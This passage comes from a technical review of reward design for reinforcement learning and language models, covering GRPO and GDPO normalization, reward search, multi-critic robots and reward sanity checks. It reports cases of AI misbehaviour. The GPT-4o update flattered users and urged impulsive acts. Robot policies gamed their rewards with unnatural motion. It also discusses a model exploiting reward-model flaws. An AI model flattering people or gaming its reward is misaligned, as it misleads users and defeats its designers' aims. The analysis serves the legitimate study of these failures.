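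Each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, except for CARD, which trained four. REvolve did best overall, though RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

The researchers also switched 30 features of these methods on and off across nine tasks, and only four clearly helped, including summarizing the feedback before giving it to the language model. Feedback on each reward term was not among the four, although in the original Eureka paper, removing it lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6% on a set of tasks. The two results don't contradict each other, because the language model and tasks were different, but they suggest that advice on how to revise a reward transfers poorly between projects.

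The language model's focus on coefficients in later rounds may not be the only reason for the study's diminishing returns. If every candidate were an independent guess with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n guesses would average

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is 0.89 after one round of eight, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after five. When a search keeps its best result, its gains shrink like this even if it learns nothing from earlier rounds.

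To separate the effect of feedback from that of extra guesses, another experiment limited Eureka to 16 candidates on each of ten robot-arm tasks and divided them in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The division made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it), a single round did worst. Feedback from earlier attempts therefore seems to help mainly on tasks that the first guesses don't solve.

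Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to those the benchmarks' designers had written. The researchers measured the distance between them for four methods on the ten robot-arm tasks, using a scale where 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. This isn't necessarily a fault, since rewards closer to the originals did not produce better policies. But a team can't assume that its reward is approaching a correct formula just because its scores are improving.

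### High scores and strange behavior

Two of the benchmark study's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and judged whether each policy had done the task and whether it had done it in the way they expected. Of the 67 humanoid policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the nine flailed their limbs.

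The exact ratings don't mean much because there were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study. They agreed fairly well on whether a policy had done the task but less well on whether it looked natural. The problem with the humanoid reward is evident even without their ratings. The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. Further searching for a higher score on this measure would therefore not reliably produce a normal walk.

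Unnatural behavior was less common on the other tasks. Of all 75 clips rated highly for doing the task, 11 were rated low for naturalness. Some faults were impossible to see. A robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Revising from a description of the behavior

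Repeated revision has worked better when the feedback describes what the robot did. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. A robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package. In Reward Design Agent (RDA), a language model that can interpret images splits the instruction into steps, watches the trained robot, rates each step and explains what went wrong.

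RDA's robot delivered the package reliably within the first two rounds, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso. The model detected that the hands had only weak contact and changed the reward, multiplying the bonus for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the robot gets no bonus for moving the package. This works much like a gated reward, and changing the coefficients in the old sum would not have had the same effect. Over five rounds, the robot's rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while its success at the task could not rise any further. Eureka's robot was rated 0.28 for following the instruction.

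This is the clearest case here of revision moving behavior toward what someone asked for, but a second language model gave the ratings. In the benchmark study, this kind of judge was less accurate on high-scoring policies, so its feedback may get worse as the robot improves. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their method completes some tasks less often than Eureka does, which may be a side effect of the improvement.

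Better feedback didn't remove every conflict between terms. In a basketball task, the robot had to catch a ball and then throw it into the hoop. The reward for catching consistently kept the robot from trying to throw. Lee and colleagues suggest telling the policy which step it is on, which would change what the policy can observe and not just its reward.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an account of a GPT-4o update that went wrong. The company had several candidate improvements, including changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and newer data. As usual, it tested them separately and then combined them into one model. The update reached all users on April 25, 2025. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

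OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that the new signal from user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users can favor agreeable answers.

Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this check partly repeated the new reward signal and was likely to share its bias. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

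The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It did not try to repair the new model with another reward term. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics are good.

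The account fits the parcel robot, whose three penalties were each harmless alone but together stopped it from working. However, OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals or a comparison of models trained with and without each change. The user ratings alone might have caused most of the problem, and the separate tests might have missed it because they didn't measure sycophancy either.

### One added term in DeepSeek-R1

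*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports the drawback of adding a single term to a reward function. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for correct answers and one for the required format. During training, its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

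For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek scored the share of a model's reasoning that was in the right language and added that score directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point. A correct answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language then gets 1.5 points, and a wrong answer with all its reasoning in the right language gets 1. The model can gain up to a full point for readability without solving the problem. DeepSeek compared results with and without the term and found that it slightly reduced performance. The company kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

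DeepSeek limited the influence of some other terms. It applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final summary of each answer, to reduce interference with the reasoning. It scored answers to each general question for either helpfulness or safety, not both. In the last stage of training, it used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

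In this case the revision did what DeepSeek wanted, with a modest loss in performance. The company could judge that loss because it measured performance separately and had isolated the term's effect.

### The missing experiment

None of these sources reports a controlled study that adds terms one at a time and measures every objective after each addition. Booth and colleagues let the experts change the reward and the algorithm together. The automated searches change several terms at once and mostly report a single score. DeepSeek isolated one term, and OpenAI's problems appeared only after it had combined several changes. Kim and colleagues' work on a simulated legged robot provides the closest record, with four measures tracked as engineers added three penalties, but it covers only one task and one order of additions.

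A suitable study would fix the training algorithm and its settings, repeat every training run several times, and measure all the objectives from the start, including those that don't have a term yet. It would add the same terms in different orders, because the order may affect the final weights if the designer tunes each one as it is added. It would also need a comparison group in which the designer retunes the original terms just as many times without adding any. Otherwise, improvements from the extra tuning could hide the harm a new term does to the other objectives.

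Such a study would be feasible in simulation. Adding ten terms in three different orders, with five training runs after each addition, would take 150 runs. A comparison group of the same size would bring the total to 300, and tuning the weights at each step might raise it to 3,000, which is still fewer than the tens of thousands of policies trained for the benchmark study.

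## Whether the conflict lies in the objectives or in the training method

Even a study that added terms one at a time would leave the source of a conflict uncertain. If a robot slows down when its designers add a safety term, speed and safety may conflict, or the training algorithm may have missed a faster and safer policy. The designers have to choose a compromise only in the first case.

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, because many developers train them with an algorithm that loses information when a reward has several terms.

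### How GRPO combines several terms

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 and later used it to train R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16. The developer's software scores every answer on every term and adds the scores up. If R_j is the total for answer j, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

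where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Older algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well an average answer would score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it needs no critic.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a January paper from NVIDIA, shows the loss of information with two answers and two terms, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose that on one question the worse answer earns neither term and the better answer earns one. The totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. On another question the worse answer again earns neither term, but the better answer earns both. The totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same as before.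 Training therefore reinforces an answer that satisfies both objectives no more strongly than an answer that satisfies one.

Their alternative, GDPO, normalizes each term separately and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

When the two answers differ on one term, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. When they differ on both, each term contributes 0.71, and the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales all the advantages in a training batch so that they don't grow with the number of terms.

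In groups of two, GDPO changes only how strongly a question affects the model. In larger groups it can also separate answers that GRPO treats as equal, as in this invented group of four:

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

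Answer A does better under GDPO because it is the only correct answer, while two are short. Dividing a term by its standard deviation has the same effect as changing its weight, and the change is largest when nearly all the answers agree. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.97 for correctness. If only one is correct, it gets 3.75. GDPO therefore changes the effective weights from one question to the next, in addition to maximizing the designer's weighted sum precisely.

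GDPO does not help when two equally weighted terms are exactly opposed. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three answers in which two earn only one term and the third earns only the other, so each answer's total is 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. GDPO gives each answer a nonzero advantage on each term, but the two advantages cancel when added.

A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean and leave out the division, which also separates totals of (0, 1) from (0, 2). When Liu and colleagues tried this on a model learning to use software tools, its answers had the required format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

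### Accuracy and length in mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. An answer earned one point for being correct and one point for being at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The table gives results on AIME, a competition for American high-school students. "Overlong" is the share of answers above the token limit.

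| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Overlong before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and answer length for all three models. Each model was tested on five mathematics benchmarks, and GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, by at most 0.9 points.

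The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the largest gain, 6.3 points, amounts to about two problems. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for mathematics, but they trained five times per method on the tool-use task. There, the smaller of two models averaged 32.8% accuracy under GDPO and 30.2% under GRPO. It also followed the format more often under GDPO.

How the smallest mathematics model changed during training is probably better evidence than the final scores. Under both methods, the model learned within about 100 steps to keep its answers short, while its correctness fell. It then regained correctness, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 of the 500 steps, the GRPO model's correctness began to fall again and its longest answers became much longer. A trade-off between accuracy and length can't explain both getting worse, so the problem at that stage was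 the training.

Neither method fully restored the accuracy that the models had on AIME before training. Some hard problems may simply need more than 4,000 tokens.

### Smaller weights and a gated reward

A designer who sees accuracy fall would naturally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They then repeated the experiment with a gated reward, which gave the point for length only if the answer was correct. Each cell shows AIME accuracy, then the share of overlong answers.

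| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight hardly changed the share of overlong answers, which stayed below 5% even at a quarter of the original weight. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a model maximizes the easier term first unless the weights differ enough to compensate for the difference in difficulty.

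The form of the reward may explain it equally well. Suppose that on a hard problem a long answer is correct 30% of the time and a short one 10%. With a weight of 0.25 on length, the short answer earns 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 on average and the long one earns 0.30, so even a perfect optimizer would choose the short answer. With the gate, the short answer earns only 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125, less than the long answer's 0.30. Even at a weight of 1, the short answer would earn only 0.20. On an easy problem, where a short answer is correct 90% of the time and a long one 95%, the short answer earns more with or without the gate.

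The results fit this arithmetic. With the gate and a weight of 1, GDPO left 12.3% of answers overlong on AIME but only 1.4% on MATH, an easier benchmark. The gated GDPO model was also more accurate on AIME than the original model (57.7% against 55.4%) and gave far fewer overlong answers. Part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and brevity came from rewarding short wrong answers.

### A third term in the coding reward

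In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how performance on two objectives changes when a third gets its own reward term. They trained the same model to write programs, first with a term for the share of tests passed and a gated term for length, then again with an added term worth one point if the program compiled and ran without errors. They measured errors in both cases, so the results show how the new term affects all three objectives. The table shows their results averaged over four coding benchmarks.

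| Training | Tests passed | Overlong | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two terms | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GRPO, three terms | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, two terms | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GDPO, three terms | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

The new term had its intended effect under both methods, but its side effects differed. Under GRPO, overlong answers increased on three of the four benchmarks, while the share of tests passed rose on three. Under GDPO, the share of tests passed fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points, while overlong answers increased on two and decreased on two.

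A designer who used only GRPO would conclude that avoiding errors conflicts with brevity, and one who used only GDPO would conclude that it conflicts with correctness. The second conflict is plausible because a program that runs without errors but prints a wrong answer still earns the full point for avoiding errors. The gain in tests passed under GRPO suggests that its two-term run could have done better. The experiment covers one model and one added term, without repeated runs, but few others record every objective before and after adding a term.

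### Later refinements and their disagreements with GDPO

Three papers from June to September 2026 agree with GDPO that GRPO handles several reward terms badly, but disagree about the cause or the remedy.

#### Weights that follow the stage of training

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPO amplifies noise. A model learns some reward terms sooner than others, and its answers then differ only slightly on the terms it has learned. GDPO divides these small differences by a similarly small standard deviation. In the paper's example, deviations of 0.05 on a nearly mastered term become advantages of 1.41, while the only answer to succeed on a term the model is still learning gets 1.73 for that term. If that answer is 0.05 below average on the mastered term, its total is 0.32, which is lower than the 0.84 for an answer that failed on the other term but was 0.05 above average on the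 mastered one.

The SAW method makes each term's weight proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean over the current batch. If 95% of answers are short enough and 50% are correct, the length term gets about 19% of the total weight and the correctness term 81%, whereas GDPO would give each 50%.

The gains are small. On a test of tool use, SAW raised GDPO's score from 33.8% to 34.0% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 35.6% to 36.6% on one with 3 billion. On the larger model, plain GRPO scored 36.3%, higher than plain GDPO. Liu and colleagues had found that GDPO scored higher than GRPO on an earlier version of the same test.

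#### Less weight on mastered terms

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose SA-MRPO, which looks at how close each term is to its maximum. If s is a term's average score as a share of its possible range, its weight becomes

$$\tilde{w} = w\,(1 - s)^{\gamma}$$

At γ = 0, SA-MRPO is the same as GDPO. At γ = 0.75, the setting they prefer for one group of tests, the length term in the example above gets 15% of the weight. If an answer's advantage for length is one and a half times as large as its disadvantage for correctness, GDPO makes that answer more likely, but SA-MRPO makes it less likely for any γ above about 0.18.

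Across 15 mathematics comparisons with GDPO, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 but produced more overlong answers in 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent a mastered term from getting worse. They also note that a low score doesn't prove that a higher one is attainable. If the remaining problems are beyond the model's ability, correctness keeps a large weight but can't improve.

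Reducing the weight of a term the model has mastered makes sense for length, where an occasional long answer does little harm. It would be riskier for safety, because a chatbot that answers safely 99% of the time has nearly mastered the term, yet the remaining 1% may be what its developer cares about most. A constraint would instead raise the weight whenever the model broke the constraint's limit.

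#### Correlations among the terms

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, disagree with GDPO more directly. They keep the designer's weighted sum and change only the divisor:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{m} \rho_{km}}}$$

Here ρ_km is the correlation between terms k and m within the group, and a term that has the same value for all the answers counts as zero. In the two-answer example, totals of 0 and 1 involve one varying term, so the divisor is 1 and the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5. Totals of 0 and 2 involve two perfectly correlated terms, so the four correlations add up to 4, the divisor is 2, and the advantages are again −0.5 and 0.5.

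CorrGRPO thus restores the equality that GDPO was meant to remove. GDPO is right if the terms measure separate objectives, such as correctness and brevity, because an answer that satisfies both is better than one that satisfies only one. But if the terms largely duplicate each other, as "the program compiles" and "the program runs" do, counting both exaggerates the achievement, and CorrGRPO is right. In a group of only two answers, however, any two terms that vary are perfectly correlated, so the correlation in such a small group can't show whether the terms are duplicates.

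For a single question, CorrGRPO pushes the model in the same direction as GRPO and changes only how much the question counts. If this reweighting alone improves training, ties between different combinations of terms may not be GRPO's main weakness. Hu and colleagues trained coding models with a seven-term reward. Under CorrGRPO, their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 24.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 15.8% under GRPO and 16.2% under GDPO, but fewer of its programs ran without errors (80.7%, against 85.5% under GRPO). Adding CorrGRPO's divisor to GDPO on the same model lowered average accuracy over four benchmarks from 48.9% to 48.2%. On their three smaller models, average accuracy under GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 points.

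### Conflicting gradients

The methods above change the scores that training uses, while other researchers look for conflict in the updates to the network. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would improve that objective fastest. Two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart, so a small step along one makes the other objective worse.

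Suppose a network has two parameters, the gradient for speed is (1, 0) and the gradient for safety is (−3, 3). Their sum is (−2, 3), and a step in that direction reduces speed. PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2 \quad \text{if } g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$$

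The speed gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the safety gradient becomes (0, 3). Their sum, (0.5, 3.5), improves both objectives.

PCGrad can stop at whatever compromise it reaches first, which may not be the best one under the designer's weights. CAGrad, from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), stays closer to the weighted sum. Among the directions within a set distance of the average gradient, it picks the one that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives.

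A conflict between gradients doesn't imply a conflict between objectives. In the example, the gradients are 135 degrees apart, but both objectives can still improve. At a policy on the Pareto front where speed and safety conflict, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. PCGrad then has no direction that improves both objectives.

Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on whether such corrections are needed. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, found that a plain sum of the objectives, combined with the usual techniques for stabilizing and regularizing a network, matched or beat specialized methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, by Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, tested language and vision models and found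 that specialized methods gave no gain over well-tuned fixed weights.

Both studies concern networks that learn several tasks, which is a somewhat different problem from having several terms in one reward. He and colleagues' results on tool use are closer to the reward problem and are also mixed. Adding a gradient-based weighting method to GRPO raised the smaller model's score from 32.6% to 33.4% but lowered the larger model's from 36.3% to 35.6%. Such methods also need several extra passes through the network at each step, which takes a lot of compute for a language model.

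### Separate critics in robots

Robot designers usually train with a critic, and some now use one critic for each group of terms. In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to walk and move its hand along a path at the same time. Walking is easiest with a level body, but tilting the body extends the arm's reach. The researchers used one critic for walking, one for the arm and one for the timing of the feet. They normalized the three advantages separately and added them, much as GDPO does for language models.

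To test how much the weights mattered, the researchers multiplied all the reward terms for walking, or all those for the arm, by 5 or 10. With a single critic, the robot learned only the task whose terms were enlarged, while with separate critics it learned both tasks in every case.

The normalization largely guarantees this result. Multiplying a group's terms by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation of its advantage by 10, and the division cancels the change. This removes accidental differences in scale between groups, but it also means designers can't set priorities between groups in the usual way, by scaling their rewards. A designer who cares more about walking has to weight the advantages instead, as Yu and colleagues did for their stair-climbing humanoid. The experiment doesn't show whether the separate critics or the separate normalization made the difference.

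Yardımcı (2026), in *Critic Architecture Matters*, compared one critic with two on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to reach targets with its hand. A reach counted as valid if the hand came close enough to the target, had moved far enough and arrived in time. These are the results when the robot was standing:

| Training run | Valid reaches | Steps to reach a target | Valid reaches per 1,000 steps |
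|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, fingers held open | 53.8% | 22.6 | 7.0 |
| One critic, fingers under its control | 59.4% | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| Two critics | 65.2% | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| Two critics and five anti-gaming measures | 60.9% | 5.8 | 13.0 |

In the original test, the robot with two critics reached targets 3.5 times as fast as the robot with one. But that test held the fingers open, and the single-critic robot had controlled its fingers for most of its training. When Yardımcı let it control them again, the ratio fell to 1.3. With finger control restored, the two robots also had almost equal rates of valid reaches in a walking test, at 62.5% and 63.1%.

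The remaining gap could have many causes. The two robots followed different training schedules, controlled different numbers of joints and had different reward weights. Their algorithms also computed and applied the advantages differently. Each result comes from a single run without a fixed random seed, and the test made the single-critic robot walk with a leg policy it had not trained with. Yardımcı lists these problems and says the comparison can't isolate the effect of the critic. Isolating it would take several pairs of runs that differ only in the critic.

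Yardımcı noticed that a policy might collect accidental reaches when a new target appeared near the hand, and added measures against such gaming. The revised training placed targets at a minimum distance and counted only valid reaches. It also rewarded movement toward the target, penalized stillness, used the rate of valid reaches to decide when to make the task harder, and checked for signs of gaming. The robot trained with these measures was slightly faster than the one trained without them, but a smaller share of its reaches were valid. Its training had also started with an untrained arm policy and followed a different schedule, so the added measures may not have caused the lower share.

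### A test that separates the two causes

A team can test where a conflict came from by switching to a better training method, keeping the model, data and reward terms the same, and measuring each objective separately. If every objective improves, the old policy was not on the Pareto front, and the apparent conflict at that point came from the training. If one improves and another gets worse, the new method may only have changed the effective weights, as GDPO and its successors all can. The team should therefore try several weights with the old method too, or it may credit the new one with a gain that ordinary tuning would have produced.

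Liu and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model come close to meeting these conditions. They trained it with GRPO at four weights on length, with and without the gate. For each of these eight versions, a GDPO version with the same kind of reward had higher average accuracy over the five benchmarks and fewer overlong answers. Wang and colleagues independently compared the two methods, using a different length term and two or three training runs per method. GDPO averaged 42.6% accuracy and 487 tokens per answer, while GRPO averaged 33.2% and 834 tokens. Much of the conflict that GRPO users see between accuracy and length therefore probably comes from GRPO.

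The later methods don't pass as clearly. In the same experiment, SA-MRPO raised accuracy to 49.9%, but its answers averaged 856 tokens, so it may have moved to another point on the same front. It beat SAW by 2.5 points at almost the same length, though results varied by about 2 points between training runs. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to carry out tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in its data. With CorrGRPO, the model completed 20 of 21 ordinary tasks instead of 11, but 6 of 390 attacks succeeded, when none had before. Most developers might accept that trade-off.

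Failing the test doesn't prove that the objectives conflict, because a method that improves both may not have been invented yet. Liu and colleagues trained 16 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, and none scored above 55% on AIME while keeping overlong answers below 10%. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the length term began to fall at 1,024 tokens. The original model scored 50% on AIME, and the best trained version scored 28%. A tighter limit on length makes it more likely that the remaining conflict lies in the objectives.

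## How conflicts can be detected early

Finding the source of a conflict can take many training runs, so a designer who is about to add a term wants a warning before training begins. Some conflicts can be detected that early because the revised reward gives a higher score to behavior that everyone would reject. A conflict between two good policies is harder to foresee because it often appears only once the agent is good at the task.

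### Sanity checks for a reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for a reward function. It applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studies ten of these in detail.

| Check | Question for the designer | Finding in driving research |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 publications used such terms |
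| Preference order | Does a plainly worse trip score higher? | Yes in 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does the reward accept? | All 9 accept more than a drunk teenager causes |
| Loopholes | Does the reward encourage a fault seen in the trained agent? | No catastrophic cases |
| Missing outcomes | Does something that matters have no term? | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Not counted |
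| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward to make the agent do better? | Yes in all 8 cases where the designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the publication leave out the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending an episode? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. The check for loopholes needs a trained agent, but a designer can do most of the others on paper.

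#### A crash that scores higher than a parked car

The check on preference order takes a few lines of arithmetic. One reward in the survey, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point for each meter of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometer per hour of added speed. It subtracts 2 points if the car is entirely in the other lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues compare a parked car with one that sets out on a 1-kilometer route, reaches 60 kilometers per hour, and crashes halfway in the wrong lane:

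$$500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501$$

The parked car scores 0. The reward penalizes collisions, but the penalty for wrecking the car cancels out the reward for only 0.02 millimeters of progress. The penalty for total damage would have to exceed 501 points for the parked car to score higher, or 5,001 points on a 10-kilometer route.

A reward that ranks outcomes in the wrong order can still have a best policy that avoids crashing. A completed trip earns 1,003 points under the same reward, so a car that can drive safely scores highest by completing the trip. The fault matters when a safe trip isn't possible, as in a snowstorm, because the car then scores more by setting out and crashing than by staying parked. Also, one of the seven failed rewards was written for a racing game, where crashes matter less.

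#### How many crashes a reward accepts

The risk-tolerance check applies to rewards that rank the parked car correctly. Another reward in the survey, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 points per time step and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for reaching the other side. A successful crossing scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting score the same when

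$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1 - p)$$

which gives p ≈ 0.835. A car that crashes on one crossing in seven therefore still scores higher by driving than by waiting. If a company would accept at most one crash in 10,000 crossings, the same equation gives a collision penalty of about 18,000 points instead of 10.

Such a heavy penalty could teach a car that still drives badly never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper weight as the car's driving improves.

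The parcel team could have used the same kind of comparison before any training, by scoring a nearly motionless robot under the final reward and seeing that it would score highest. The check for redundant terms would probably not have helped, because energy, smoothness and wear are different outcomes, even though standing still improves all three.

### Ranking recorded behavior

Hand-made comparisons cover only the failures a designer thinks of, but recordings of earlier agents add failures that actually happened. A designer can score a recorded trajectory, meaning what an agent observed and did during an episode, under any new reward without training anything, as long as the recording contains what the new term measures.

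Some automated systems already check new rewards against earlier trajectories or preferences. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD stores trajectories from earlier rounds and rejects a new reward that doesn't score the successful ones above the failures. A system for the racing game Gran Turismo trains only on the candidate rewards that agree best with earlier preferences. The benchmark study did not test CARD with and without its ranking check, so it can't show how much the check contributes.

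Success and failure are coarse labels. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's full ranking. For every pair of trajectories, they check whether the reward and the person put the same one ahead. If the two agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, and there are no ties, the trajectory alignment coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

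A coefficient of 1 means the reward and a person rank every pair of options the same way, and −1 means they rank every pair in opposite ways. In a driving example, a successful trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, while most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings differ on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The full formula also adjusts for ties.

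Suppose the parcel team ranks its four policies, from best to worst, as P2, P3, P1, P4. With only the task term, the coefficient is 0.33. It rises to 0.67 when the team adds energy saving, stays there when they add smoothness, and falls to −0.33 when they add low wear. From this drop, the team could have spotted the problem with the last term before they trained anything.

But this calculation includes P4, which the team had never seen. With recordings of only P1, P2 and P3, the coefficient is 0.33 both before and after the team adds low wear, so the check gives no warning. The recordings have to include behavior that the new term might encourage. For a penalty, that usually means a recording of the agent doing nothing, which is easy to make. Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied behavior for the same reason, and they get it by partially training agents on several rewards.

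#### Two studies with practitioners

Eleven practitioners in the 2025 study chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the grid task that Booth and colleagues had given their experts. When they saw only the rewards and the ranked trajectories, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked it 93% of the time. Twelve trajectories were enough to compute coefficients that closely tracked those from 1,200. The ranking came from the task's own score, not from a person. A real team would have to rank the trajectories itself, and the study did not count the time that would take.

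In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven people tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down on a pad between two flags. Everyone could see how the current weights scored each pair of recorded landings, and six of the eleven also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

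The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but the groups are very small. The standard error of the lower figure is also 20 points, which implies that one of the five rewards worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever. The coefficient did not save much work, since people who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who did not.

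The coefficient doesn't change when a designer adds potential-based shaping if the two trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The proof assumes that trajectories never end, so recordings that stop early would need the correction Grześ describes.

### Distances between rewards

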